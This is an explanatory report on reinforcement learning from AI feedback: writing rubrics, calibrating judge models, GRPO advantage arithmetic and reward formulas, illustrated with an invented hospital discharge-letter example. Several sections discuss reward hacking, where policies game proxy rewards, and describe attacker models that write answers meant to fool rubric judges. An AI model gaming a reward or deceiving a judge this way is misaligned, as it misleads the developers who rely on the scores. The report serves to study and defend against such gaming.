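# Writing rubrics and calibrating judge models for reinforcement learning from AI feedback

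## How a model is trained on another model's judgments

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) is a family of methods for training a language model in which a second language model, rather than a person, evaluates the answers. It grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, a model learns to predict their choices, and training pushes the language model towards answers with high predicted approval. This typically takes tens of thousands of human comparisons, which are slow and expensive to collect. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes RLAIF as replacing the probability that a person prefers one answer to another with the probability that an AI model does. The key questions are how well the AI model's preferences match human judgment and how its bias affects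 the trained model.

A program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem or run the tests on a piece of code, and developers can train a model directly on the result. They use AI feedback for tasks where no such program exists, like writing summaries, medical explanations and letters.

### Terms and a running example

The policy is the language model in training. The judge is the language model that scores the policy's answers, and some papers call it the verifier or the grader. In the methods this report focuses on, the judge works from a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, usually with weights. The word comes from educational measurement, where rubrics were used to make implicit judgments of quality explicit and reproducible, according to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026). A criterion is one item of the rubric, which an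 answer can meet fully, partly or not at all. Presence criteria reward an answer for containing something, while absence criteria penalise it for a fault. A verdict is the judge's decision on one criterion for one answer. The reward is a single number computed from the verdicts, and the policy is trained to increase it.

Suppose a hospital wants a model that rewrites discharge notes, which doctors write for other doctors, as letters that patients can follow. The policy writes the letters. The judge receives the note, the letter and a rubric, which might include a criterion that the letter must name every medicine the patient should take at home, with its dose. A ward nurse reads each letter and decides whether to sign it, and only signed letters go out. Patients read the letters too, but the nurse is the intended user, meaning the person whose judgment of the answers the reward is supposed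 to represent.

### Preferences or scores

AI feedback can be used to train the policy in two ways. The judge may compare pairs of answers, and its preferences are used to train a separate reward model that scores each new answer. Alternatively, the judge may score the answers itself during training, and its score is the reward.

The early work used preferences. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic tried to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harm. They first had a model criticise and revise its own answers to provocative prompts using written principles, then fine-tuned a model on the revisions. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt. A feedback model received both answers and one of 16 principles, drawn at random, and picked the less harmful answer in a multiple-choice format. The probabilities it assigned to the two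 options became the label. The researchers mixed 182,831 of these comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, trained a preference model on the mixture, and used its score as the reward.

Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful than assistants that had learned from human feedback alone. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because these crowdworkers had instructions to prefer non-evasive answers when the answers were equally harmless, while the people who supplied the older labels had probably rewarded evasiveness. People still supplied all the labels for helpfulness.

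Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023) compared AI and human feedback more directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They trained policies on each kind of preference for three tasks and asked people to rate the results. Raters preferred the AI-feedback policy to a baseline without reinforcement learning 71% of the time for summaries and 63% for helpful dialogue, against 73% and 64% for the human-feedback policy. When raters compared the two policies with each other, neither had a statistically significant advantage. On the third task, harmless dialogue, raters considered 88% of the AI-feedback policy's answers harmless, against 76% for human feedback and 64% for the baseline. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

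Lee and colleagues also tested the second form of feedback, which they called direct-RLAIF, to avoid the problem of a reward model going stale. A reward model learns from answers that the policy wrote before training, and as the policy changes, its answers look less and less like those examples. In direct-RLAIF, the judge rates every new answer from 1 to 10. The method weights each possible rating by the probability the judge assigns to it, adds them up and rescales the total. Raters preferred summaries from a policy trained this way 60% of the time over those from a policy trained with a reward model that had learned from the preferences of a judge of the same size. However, direct-RLAIF requires running the judge on every answer throughout training.

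The same experiments give mixed evidence on how good the judge has to be. The largest judge agreed with human preferences on 78% of summary pairs and the smallest on 63%. Yet the policy trained with the smallest judge beat the baseline 68% of the time, which was not significantly different from the 71% for the policy trained with the largest. In a separate test, two policies differed only in how well their AI labels agreed with people, and the one with the better labels won significantly more often. As Lee and colleagues acknowledge, two policies are too few to support a firm conclusion.

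### From a constitution to a rubric for each prompt

Constitutional AI used one set of 16 principles for all prompts. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) treats a constitution and a rubric as the same kind of object at different levels of generality. A constitution states what matters before anyone has seen the prompt, whereas a rubric is specific to one prompt. In 2025, researchers began to use prompt-specific rubrics as the reward itself.

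In *Rubrics as Rewards*, a central paper in this shift, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a strong model use reference answers to write 7 to 20 weighted criteria for each of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, then judged the policy's answers. On HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations with physician-written rubrics, their best variant scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than a policy trained with a judge that simply rated answers from 1 to 10. A single list of generic criteria for all prompts did worse than the prompt-specific rubrics because it missed what each prompt required.

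Part of these gains could reflect habits that GPT-4o-mini in particular rates highly, because it both supplied the reward in training and graded the benchmark. The best variant gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for one overall rating, rather than adding up separate verdicts.

### One training step

Gunjal and colleagues trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. Earlier methods needed an additional network, often about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect on a given prompt. In GRPO, the policy instead writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and their average reward is used as the estimate. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 answers, and Gunjal and colleagues used groups of 16.

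Suppose that the policy in the hospital example writes four letters from one discharge note, and that the rubric has five presence criteria of equal weight. Each answer's advantage is

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The rewards below have a mean of 0.5. Their squared distances from the mean are 0.09, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.09. The standard deviation is the square root of 0.09, or 0.3.

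| Letter | Criteria met | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.00 |
| B | 3 of 5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.33 |
| C | 3 of 5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.33 |
| D | 0 of 5 | 0.0 | −0.5 | −1.67 |

The update then makes the words of letters A, B and C more probable, especially those of A, and the words of D less probable. Every word in a letter carries the same advantage, including words that had nothing to do with the score. A cap limits how much one update can gain from any single change in probability. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the advantages also depend on how the standard deviation is calculated. Dividing the sum of the squared distances by three instead of four gives a standard deviation of about 0.35 and lowers letter A's advantage to 0.87.

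Since the advantage is relative, adding 0.1 to all four rewards would not change it. If all four letters received the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the judge's verdicts on that note would have no effect on the policy.

The same arithmetic shows how a judge's error affects training. A false credit is a verdict of "met" on a criterion that the answer fails. Suppose letter A leaves out one dose, but the judge overlooks this and falsely credits the letter with its fourth criterion. With correct verdicts, the rewards would be 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0, and letters A, B and C would each have an advantage of 0.58. The false credit raises A's advantage to 1 and lowers those of B and C to 0.33, so training pushes three times as hard towards A as towards B or C, although all three letters are of the same quality. Random errors would tend to cancel out over many prompts, but an error that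 the judge makes whenever it meets a certain kind of wording keeps pushing training in the same direction.

### The penalty for drifting from the starting model

Many training set-ups also charge the policy for moving away from the model it was at the start. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For an answer that the policy writes, one takes the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the policy and its probability under the starting model; the divergence is the average of this quantity over the policy's answers. Training then tries to raise

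average reward − beta × KL divergence

where the coefficient beta sets the price of drifting. With beta at 0.1, a letter that has become ten times as probable as it was at the start contributes a charge of 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23. This is slightly more than one criterion is worth in the five-item rubric above. A higher beta keeps the policy closer to its starting point and leaves it less room to learn, while a beta of zero removes the penalty. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04 and applied the penalty token by token (a token is a word or piece of a word), so its value is not on the same scale as the illustration.

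According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), the penalty steadies the updates, prevents excessive drift and preserves the model's existing general abilities. The hospital's policy would then learn to write better letters without losing its command of ordinary English. But the penalty contains no information about which verdicts are wrong, so it holds back good changes along with bad ones.

### Why the reward is a proxy

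The hospital wants letters that the nurse would approve, but training uses only the judge's score. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call the difference between the true objective and the reward the proxy gap. Under human feedback, the reward compresses people's judgments into a score, while under AI feedback it compresses another model's approximation of those judgments, including that model's blind spots. Rubrics make the standard easier to inspect but don't close the gap. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) write in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that rewards from rubrics "remain proxy objectives".

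Reward hacking happens when a policy's reward rises but what developers wanted the reward to measure stays the same or gets worse. The policy doesn't have to intend this, since the update reinforces any response that scored above its group's average. Bai and colleagues saw a mild case in 2022, when their overtrained assistant answered most hostile prompts with stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

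*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), an early study from OpenAI, measured over-optimisation using a large "gold" reward model in place of human labelers, because collecting enough human labels for a precise measurement would have been too expensive. The researchers trained smaller reward models on the gold model's preferences, then trained policies against the smaller models. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. The researchers relate this to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target.

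They also found simple formulas for the curve. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n, which means sampling n answers and keeping the one with the highest score, the gain in gold score was close to

gain = d × (a − b × d)

with a and b as constants fitted to the data. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back to zero at twice that distance, where the selected answers are no better on average than those of the untrained model. For reinforcement learning the term b × d becomes b × log d, so the decline sets in more gradually. Larger reward models, and more comparisons to train them on, gave higher gold scores.

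Later work has tried to estimate how far a policy can safely move from its starting point. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Doubling the useful divergence therefore requires squaring the number of comparisons, for example from a thousand to a million. This rule applies to reward models trained on comparisons, so it gives no safe distance for an off-the-shelf judge that works from a rubric and has no such training set.

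*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same rise and fall when the reward for GRPO came from language-model judges that scored without prior reasoning, so the pattern is not limited to the older kind of reward model. The KL penalty does not reliably fix the problem. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, it acted much like stopping the training early and did not yield a better gold score at a given distance, although they warn that this may depend on the settings. Liu and colleagues left it out because it had not improved their results. Arguably, then, most of the protection has to come from the quality of the rubric and the judge. To test that quality independently, researchers use a reference judge, which is a stronger judge or a panel of them that checks results and never supplies the training reward.

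### Two meanings of calibration

In statistics, a model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. About 80% of the verdicts that a well-calibrated judge gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Bai and colleagues use the word in this sense when they describe the probabilities of their feedback model. Practitioners also use "calibrating a judge" to mean collecting human labels and adjusting the judge's prompt until its scores agree with them, as Wolfe recommends in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*.

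A judge can be calibrated in one sense and not in the other. It may agree with the nurse on nearly every letter and still assign 99% confidence to the few it gets wrong. Or it may be right about 60% of the time when it assigns 60% confidence, yet be of little use as a source of reward. The practitioners' sense, which covers the rubric as well as the judge and its prompt, matters more before training. Unless stated otherwise, calibration here means adjusting all three until the scores match the intended user's judgment.

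### The work before training

For the discharge letters, the work would run in this order:

1. The developers write the rubric, turning what the nurse expects of a letter into criteria that a judge can apply.
2. They choose the formula that converts the verdicts on a letter into one reward.
3. They compare candidate judges on letters that the policy itself has written, and select one.
4. They measure that judge against a calibration set, i.e. letters that people have labelled criterion by criterion.
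5. They read the letters with the highest and the lowest scores together with the nurse, to see whether the nurse would place them at the same ends.
6. They revise the rubric and the judge prompt wherever the scores and the nurse disagree, and repeat the checks before any training begins.

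## Writing the criteria

A judge model needs written criteria, and its scores depend heavily on how developers write them. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) treats the judge and its rubric as one measuring instrument, because the same judge produces different scores with a different rubric. In the paper's example, a rubric asks only for a "helpful, factual, and clear" answer, and a judge using it may give a high score to a fluent reply that invents a 60-day return window when the shop's policy allows 30 days.

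For the discharge letters, developers can start with a stack of letters that the nurse would refuse to sign. They can turn specific complaints into criteria, such as "It leaves out the water tablets" or "Nobody outside the hospital knows what this abbreviation means." If the nurse says only "It isn't very good," they need to ask why before writing a criterion.

### Wording a criterion

Published guidance on wording is fairly consistent. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of legal and financial questions, required each criterion to test one thing, to be clear enough that most readers would apply it the same way, and to contain all the information needed for a verdict. *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds that a rubric should separate good answers from weaker ones. The table applies this advice to the hospital example, with invented criteria.

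| Requirement | Weak criterion | Repaired criterion |
|---|---|---|
| It tests one thing | The letter lists the medicines and explains when to seek help. | Two criteria, one for the medicines and one for the warning signs. |
| The judge can decide it from the note and the letter | The patient will understand the letter. | The letter explains every medical term in everyday words where it first occurs. |
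| It states what counts as meeting it | The letter deals with follow-up appropriately. | The letter gives the date of every follow-up appointment in the note. |
| It separates letters that differ | The letter is polite. | The letter names every medicine for use at home, with the dose stated in the note. |

When a criterion has two parts, a failing grade doesn't show which part failed. The grading prompt in *RubricHub* tells the judge to return "false" if any part of a criterion fails. A letter with a perfect list of medicines but no warning signs then scores the same as a letter with neither, so training doesn't favor the better letter. But criteria can be split too far. The nurse needs each medicine's dose along with its name, so the two belong in one criterion. Criteria should also not repeat each other, or one mistake lowers the score twice. To avoid duplicates, Roy and colleagues merge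 two criteria only if no answer could score high on one and low on the other.

The second requirement exists because the judge has the note and the letter but cannot watch a patient read the letter. "The letter gives the correct dose" may also lead the judge to rely on what it learned about the drug in training, whereas "the dose stated in the note" directs it to a text it can check. If the prompt doesn't contain the facts, the criterion has to supply them. For example, one of the sample items that Gunjal and colleagues gave their rubric-writing model names the most sensitive type of scan for stones in the ureter, so a judge can apply it without knowing any radiology.

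Words like "appropriately" leave the threshold to the judge, which may set it differently from one letter to the next. "Such as" and "including" can also change a verdict, because under the *RubricHub* grading prompt an answer can meet a criterion containing them without mentioning any of the listed examples. A letter that warns only about nausea would meet "warns about side effects, including bleeding". If the nurse is worried about bleeding, the criterion should be "warns about bleeding".

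The last requirement comes from GRPO, in which a criterion has no effect if every letter in a group meets it or every letter fails it. Developers therefore need to read letters the policy has written before choosing criteria. A criterion for a rare but serious fault, such as an invented dose, is still worth keeping even if it distinguishes between letters for only one note in fifty.

A criterion also has to give higher scores to the answers people prefer. Roy and colleagues give the example of length, which distinguishes many pairs of answers even though people prefer the longer one only about half the time. When Roy and colleagues kept only the criteria on which the preferred answers usually scored higher, the judge's agreement with human preferences rose from 65.0% to 68.6%.

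### One rubric for all prompts or one for each

A rubric written for one prompt can name the facts that a good answer must contain. *RubricRAG* (2026) compared human-written criteria at several levels of detail and found that those written for a specific query were consistently better at ranking a human-written answer above one a model had generated from randomly chosen rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues' results also favor prompt-specific criteria, but their generic list had only four equally weighted items, one of which asked for an answer that "fully answers all essential parts of the question". Their comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of generic criteria from the effect of vague wording.

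Shared rubrics have a different weakness, which is that they tend to be either broad and shallow or detailed and rarely relevant. Roy and colleagues measured both problems. One method, AgentEval, produced four criteria. On average, 82% of them applied to a given prompt, but the scores varied along only about three independent dimensions. Another method, Auto-Rubric, produced twenty criteria, but on average only 3% of them, or fewer than one, applied to a given prompt.

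Developers can also combine the two. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, had a model write a separate checklist for each of 130,000 instructions. In early training runs, the policy sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. They then added one universal requirement to every checklist, with the maximum weight: the answer must address the request directly, without unnecessary material, and must suit the context. (This is two tests in one item, contrary to the usual advice.)

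The hospital has less need for separate rubrics because every prompt sets the same task. A criterion about "every medicine for use at home" applies to whichever medicines each note lists. The nurse can read five such criteria in a few minutes and object to them, but could not do this with a new rubric for each of several thousand notes. However, a mistake in the shared rubric affects every letter. Prompt-specific rubrics make more sense when the prompts have little in common, as with general medical questions.

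### Yes/no verdicts and described levels

Akyürek and colleagues use yes/no criteria, as do Li and colleagues, who argue that binary verdicts make training more stable and make it easier to see which behaviour earned the reward. People can also label answers quickly with yes/no criteria, which helps when developers later compare the judge's verdicts with the nurse's.

A yes/no verdict ignores partial progress. If a letter must list all ten medicines in a note, a letter with nine of them fails just as a letter with none does. Early in training, every letter in a group might fail, and the policy would then learn nothing from the criterion. A criterion with levels could give full credit for all the medicines, half credit for at least half of them and no credit otherwise. Each level needs its own description, since a bare scale from 0 to 10 doesn't define the difference between a 6 and a 7.

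Finer scales can be noisy as well. Viswanathan and colleagues had their judge score each item from 0 to 100 and averaged 25 samples per item to reduce the variance, which made judging the slowest part of their pipeline. For requirements that a program could check exactly, such as whether a keyword appears, they also ran a program and averaged its result with the judge's score. Li and colleagues likewise use rules to check word counts and formats. The hospital could use a program instead of the judge to check whether a letter is within its length limit.

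A yes/no criterion works for medicines because the nurse is deciding whether to sign the letter, and nobody should sign one that lists only nine of the ten medicines. A scale with several levels would suit a quality that varies by degree, such as how much jargon remains.

### Setting the weights

People find it hard to say whether a requirement deserves a 6 or a 7. In *PRBench*, experts first chose one of six descriptions, then a number within its range. A critically important criterion, without which the answer fails, received 8 to 10 points, an important one 4 to 7, and a useful extra 1 to 3. Three matching categories covered faults, from −1 for a slight distraction to −10 for an error that makes the whole answer invalid or harmful. Gunjal and colleagues used four labels and converted them into fixed weights for their summed reward: 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional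 and 0.9 for Pitfall, their name for a common mistake.

The exact weights may matter less than the choice of criteria. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the importance labels from the rubric, the trained policy scored 38.8% on 1,000 HealthBench prompts, against 37.2% with the full rubric. Keeping only the Essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%. The 1.6-point gain from removing the labels is too small to show that labels do harm, but the experiment gives little reason to spend much time tuning weights.

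Still, weights determine how criteria trade off against each other, and the nurse can check those trade-offs. If the medicines are worth 5 points and the warning signs 3, a letter that includes only the medicines scores higher than one that includes only the warning signs. A good way to set the weights is to show the nurse two such letters and ask which is closer to being fit to sign.

### Writing penalties

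A penalty is easiest to apply when it describes the fault itself, so that "yes" means the fault is there. For example, one negative criterion in *PRBench* is that the answer discusses a particular section of the US tax code, which is irrelevant to the question. The *RubricHub* prompt for penalties requires each description to begin with a phrase like "Penalize if". Its grading prompt instructs the judge to decide whether the description fits, not whether the answer is good.

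Negative wording in a criterion easily reverses a verdict. In the rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues, one Pitfall is that an answer "does not mention" the risks of correcting a patient's blood acidity too fast. Under another, the answer "must not" make a certain wrong assumption about solubility. Both have a weight of −1, so a "yes" subtracts a point. This correctly penalises an answer that omits the risks, but a literal "yes" to the second item also takes a point from an answer that avoids the wrong assumption. In their summed reward, the researchers instead gave Pitfalls a positive weight and assumed positive wording, such as "avoids misinformation". This fixes the second item, but an answer would now earn credit under the first for leaving out the risks.

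Judges also appear to handle penalties badly. Li and colleagues trained one policy on positive criteria only, which scored 66.2 on HealthBench, and another on positive criteria plus penalties, which scored 63.2. They attribute the difference to the judge's low accuracy on negative criteria. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing the Pitfall criteria made no difference to the score. They suspect that a model has trouble anticipating which mistakes will matter, though ambiguous wording may also contribute.

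Despite these two results, the hospital should still score faults, because a letter can contain everything the note requires and also add a dose that nobody prescribed. The developers could write this criterion as a penalty of 4 points for an invented dose or as a credit of 4 points for a letter without one. As long as the reward is a plain sum, the two versions differ by the same 4 points on every letter, and this constant has no effect in GRPO. The better version is the one the judge applies more accurately to real letters.

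### Experts as authors

Benchmark developers in high-stakes fields have often relied on people to write the criteria. According to Chen and colleagues, HealthBench enlisted 262 physicians, and ProfBench prohibited its 38 experts from using any language model. For *PRBench*, 182 professionals wrote 19,356 criteria for 1,100 tasks. A second expert reviewed and edited each task, an automatic check looked for violations of the wording rules, and independent experts then marked each criterion as valid or not. The experts agreed on 93.9% of the criteria. Marking existing criteria is a good way to catch wrong ones, but it does little to reveal missing ones.

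The work of writing criteria grows quickly with the size of the training set. At the same number of criteria per prompt, the roughly 20,000 medical prompts that Gunjal and colleagues used would need about 350,000 criteria. A single shared rubric is practical for an expert to write, and the hospital's nurse could write or approve every word.

### Deriving criteria from a reference answer

Gunjal and colleagues had a model derive each rubric from a reference answer and asked it for 7 to 20 items in four categories. Essential items cover facts or safety checks that an answer needs to be valid. Important items cover reasoning and completeness, Optional items cover style or extra depth, and Pitfall items describe likely mistakes. The model wrote an average of 7.5 items per question, close to the minimum.

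They trained the same starting model on 3,500 HealthBench prompts with different rubrics and tested it on 1,000 others. The policy scored 35.9% with rubrics that a model had derived from reference answers, 34.8% with the physicians' rubrics, and 32.0% with rubrics that a model had written without reference answers. Much of the expertise seems to come from the reference answer, so an expert who supplies good answers may not need to write the criteria too. For the hospital, a reference answer would be a letter that the nurse has corrected and signed. Someone would then have to remove criteria that merely copy the nurse's habits, such as a favourite closing sentence.

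### Contrasting better and worse answers

A single good answer isn't enough to show which of its features matter, so *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues) gives a model a prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer and asks for criteria that explain the difference. The model writes hard rules, which the prompt states outright, and principles, which describe less explicit qualities such as sound reasoning. The same model then judges the pair using its rubric. If it picks the wrong answer, the researchers discard the rubric.

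One model with 8 billion parameters was fine-tuned to write rubrics and another to judge with them. Together, they averaged 70.1 on a set of benchmarks for judges, against 61.7 for the best rival with 7 billion parameters. The untuned model, prompted to write a rubric and then judge, averaged 57.7. Since the tuning changed both the rubric writer and the judge, the whole gain of 12.4 points can't be attributed to better rubrics.

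Hard rules helped the *OpenRubrics* judge in one case, where the prompt asked for a vivid character description in fewer than two paragraphs. The judge checked the length limit first and chose correctly, while two other judges preferred a longer answer that broke the limit.

Trained policies also improved, but by less. Liu, Xu and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward for each answer. The policy's HealthBench score rose from 21.6 to 23.8. With pairs selected using two other reward models, it rose to 22.5 and 22.7.

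Viswanathan and colleagues use contrast without human preferences. They have models of several sizes answer an instruction, and a larger model then lists the ways an answer could fail. They compared these checklists with ones the larger model wrote from the instruction alone. In a manual check of 50 instructions, the checklists based on sample answers scored 90 for testing one thing per item, against 68 for the others. They also led to better policies after training. The evidence on coverage is less clear. The manual check favoured the checklists based on sample answers, by 82 to 74, but GPT-4o favoured the others, by 69.2 to 64.8, on a larger set of 500.

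This approach would suit the hospital well because the policy can easily produce both good and bad letters, and the nurse only has to choose between them. But any bias in those choices would pass into the rubric. If the nurse tends to prefer short letters, for example, the rubric could include a criterion for brevity that patients don't need.

### Several models drafting and sharpening

*RubricHub* combines some of these ideas to write criteria for about 110,000 prompts. Several models each draft criteria from the prompt, a sample answer and the wording rules. Another step merges the drafts, combining two criteria only when they mean exactly the same thing and keeping the higher weight. Finally, a model compares two high-scoring answers and writes stricter criteria to separate them. For example, "Is the code correct?" might become "Does the code handle this particular edge case fast enough?"

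Li and colleagues trained a model with 14 billion parameters on rubrics from each stage:

| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med, a second medical benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| One model, plain prompt | 60.9 | 71.7 |
| Adding sample answers and wording rules | 63.8 | 74.1 |
| Adding drafts from several models | 65.0 | 75.6 |
| Adding stricter criteria | 66.2 | 79.5 |

The sample answers and wording rules produced the largest gain on HealthBench and required the fewest resources of the changes. In another experiment, Li and colleagues kept the medical questions of Gunjal and colleagues but replaced the rubrics with their own. This change alone raised the trained policy's HealthBench score from 47.7 to 62.1.

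The *RubricHub* guidelines recommend 3 to 25 criteria, but the finished medical and writing rubrics average more than 30. HealthBench also scores answers against long lists of criteria, so part of the gain in these results may come from answers that cover more points, even though readers sometimes want a shorter answer.

### When a rubric is worse than none

*C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026) tested whether weak rubrics do harm, using two small judges built on Tulu3-8B and Qwen3-8B. The judges had to choose between a correct answer in plain style and a more polished answer that was worse. GPT-5 rated rubrics for these pairs, and the researchers selected 300 pairs with at least one good and one bad rubric.

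| Rubric given to the judge | Tulu3-8B accuracy | Qwen3-8B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| Low quality | 39.6% | 49.3% |
| High quality | 58.5% | 74.7% |

With low-quality rubrics, the first judge did clearly worse than chance. The experiment probably exaggerates the contrast, because GPT-5 rated the rubrics partly on how well they distinguished the correct answer from the other one. But it shows that bad criteria can lead a judge to a wrong verdict it would have avoided without them.

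Kawabata and Sugawara also give a way to measure whether a rubric helps. For a pair with a known better answer, let m be the judge's margin:

m = log P(better answer) − log P(worse answer)

Let m₀ be the margin without a rubric. A rubric is helpful if m > max(0, m₀), so the judge chooses correctly and with more confidence than before. It is misleading if m < min(0, m₀). Suppose the judge gives the better letter a probability of 0.6 without a rubric, so that m₀ is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A rubric that raises the probability to 0.8 gives a margin of 1.39 and is helpful. One that lowers it to 0.3 gives a margin of −0.85 and is misleading. One that lowers it to 0.55 gives a margin of 0.20 and is neither helpful nor misleading.

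For each pair, the researchers took the most helpful and the most misleading of 16 rubrics. They used these to train a rubric writer and a judge that can reject a rubric and decide without it. When nine in ten rubrics were bad, the Qwen version of this judge was still right about 70% of the time, while an ordinary trained judge fell to 52%. A hospital with one fixed rubric has no alternative if the judge rejects it, but it can use the same margin to check the criteria beforehand. The developers would run the judge with and without each criterion on pairs of letters that the nurse has ranked, and re-examine any criterion that moves the judge away from the nurse's ranking.

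### Measuring the quality of a rubric

*PReMISE* extends the checks beyond agreement with preferences. It measures a rubric on four properties:

- **Structure.** Three judge models vote on whether each criterion tests one behaviour, is free of contradictions, is decidable from the prompt and answer, is concrete enough to score, and has a clear scope. The result is the average number of tests passed, out of five.
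- **Reliability.** Different judges should give similar scores, and one judge should give similar scores when it runs again or when someone rephrases the criterion. The measure of agreement between judges is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance.
- **Preference fit.** The rubric should apply to the prompts in question, cover several distinct qualities and help a judge predict which answer people prefer.
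- **Resistance to gaming.** An attacking model writes answers meant to score at least 7 out of 10 on a criterion while defeating its purpose. A separate model decides which high-scoring answers are real exploits, and their share of all the attempts is the "verified fool rate".

Roy and colleagues applied these measures to rubrics from six methods, using four collections of human preferences. No method came first on every measure, and a method's score on one measure did little to predict its scores on the others. The rubrics with the worst structure passed 2.12 of five tests and helped the judge predict 68.2% of preferences. A version with the best structure passed 4.45 tests but helped the judge predict 64.8%. Developers can therefore use the wording rules above to make a criterion usable, but not to determine whether it measures the right thing.

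Agreement between judges predicted gaming just as poorly. Auto-Rubric had the lowest agreement, with an alpha of 0.32, but attackers also fooled its judge least often, 30% of the time. Inverse CAI had an alpha of 0.56, among the highest, and attackers fooled its judge 52% of the time. Judges can agree because they all misread a criterion in the same way. Precise criteria can even help an attacker by providing an exact target, but closing specific loopholes worked better than returning to vague wording.

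The fool rates are approximate because people confirmed only 72.7% of the exploits that the checking model reported, and a stronger attacker might find others. *PReMISE* also doesn't cover rules that should override people's preferences, such as the ban on invented doses. That criterion should stay even if readers prefer letters with a reassuring invented dose.

### The rubric for the discharge letters

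The following rubric is an invented example of what the hospital's developers and the nurse might write. It replaces the five equal criteria used earlier to illustrate GRPO.

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Medicines: the letter names every medicine that the note lists for use at home, with the dose stated in the note. | +5 |
| Warning signs: the letter gives every symptom for which the note advises the patient to seek help. | +3 |
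| Follow-up: the letter gives the date of every follow-up appointment in the note. | +2 |
| Invented dose: the letter states a dose that the note does not give for that medicine. | −4 |
| Unexplained jargon: the letter contains a medical term or abbreviation, other than the name of a medicine, without an explanation in everyday words where it first occurs. | −2 |

The first and fourth criteria overlap on purpose. A letter that leaves out a dose loses the 5 points for medicines, and one that invents the missing dose loses those points and 4 more. If the first criterion accepted any dose, a letter with an invented dose would earn 5 − 4 = 1 point, more than the 0 points for leaving it out. The fourth criterion also penalizes a letter that lists every medicine correctly but then recommends a painkiller at a dose that isn't in the note.

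When a note contains no follow-up appointment or no warning signs, the judge prompt should specify that the corresponding criterion counts as met. This doesn't affect the comparison between letters for that note. The jargon penalty is crude because a letter with one unexplained abbreviation loses as much as a letter with ten. If the policy's letters differ mainly in how much jargon they contain, the developers should replace this criterion with a scale that describes each level of jargon use.

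## Turning verdicts into a reward

The judge returns five verdicts on each discharge letter, but GRPO needs a single number. Developers usually add up the weights, counting the penalties in one of two common ways. They can instead ask the judge for one overall score.

### Two formulas for the sum

Formula 1, which Mahmoud and colleagues use, gives credit for every presence criterion the letter meets and every penalty it avoids:

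reward = (positive weights met + penalty weights avoided) / (all weights, ignoring signs)

Formula 2 subtracts the penalties that apply and divides by the positive weights alone:

reward = (positive weights met − penalty weights that apply) / (all positive weights)

*Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) gives the reason for the smaller divisor. Avoiding a penalty adds nothing to the sum, so the most an answer can earn is the total of the positive weights. Scores range from below zero to 1.

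In the hospital's rubric, the positive weights add up to 10 and the penalties to 6. The table shows scores for five invented letters for a note that lists medicines, warning signs and a follow-up appointment.

| Letter | Formula 1 | Formula 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines and warning signs, no fault | (8 + 6) / 16 = 0.875 | 8 / 10 = 0.8 |
| Medicines, warning signs and follow-up, but an invented painkiller dose | (10 + 2) / 16 = 0.75 | (10 − 4) / 10 = 0.6 |
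| Medicines only, no fault | (5 + 6) / 16 = 0.6875 | 5 / 10 = 0.5 |
| Empty letter | (0 + 6) / 16 = 0.375 | 0 / 10 = 0 |
| Nothing the note requires, and an invented dose | (0 + 2) / 16 = 0.125 | (0 − 4) / 10 = −0.4 |

Both formulas put the letters in the same order. They would do so for any set of letters, because formula 1 is a straight-line rescaling of formula 2:

formula 1 = (10 × formula 2 + 6) / 16

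GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, so the rescaling has no effect and both formulas give the same advantages. Without that division, formula 1 shrinks every reward gap between letters to 10/16 of its size under formula 2, so rubrics with heavy penalties have less influence on training.

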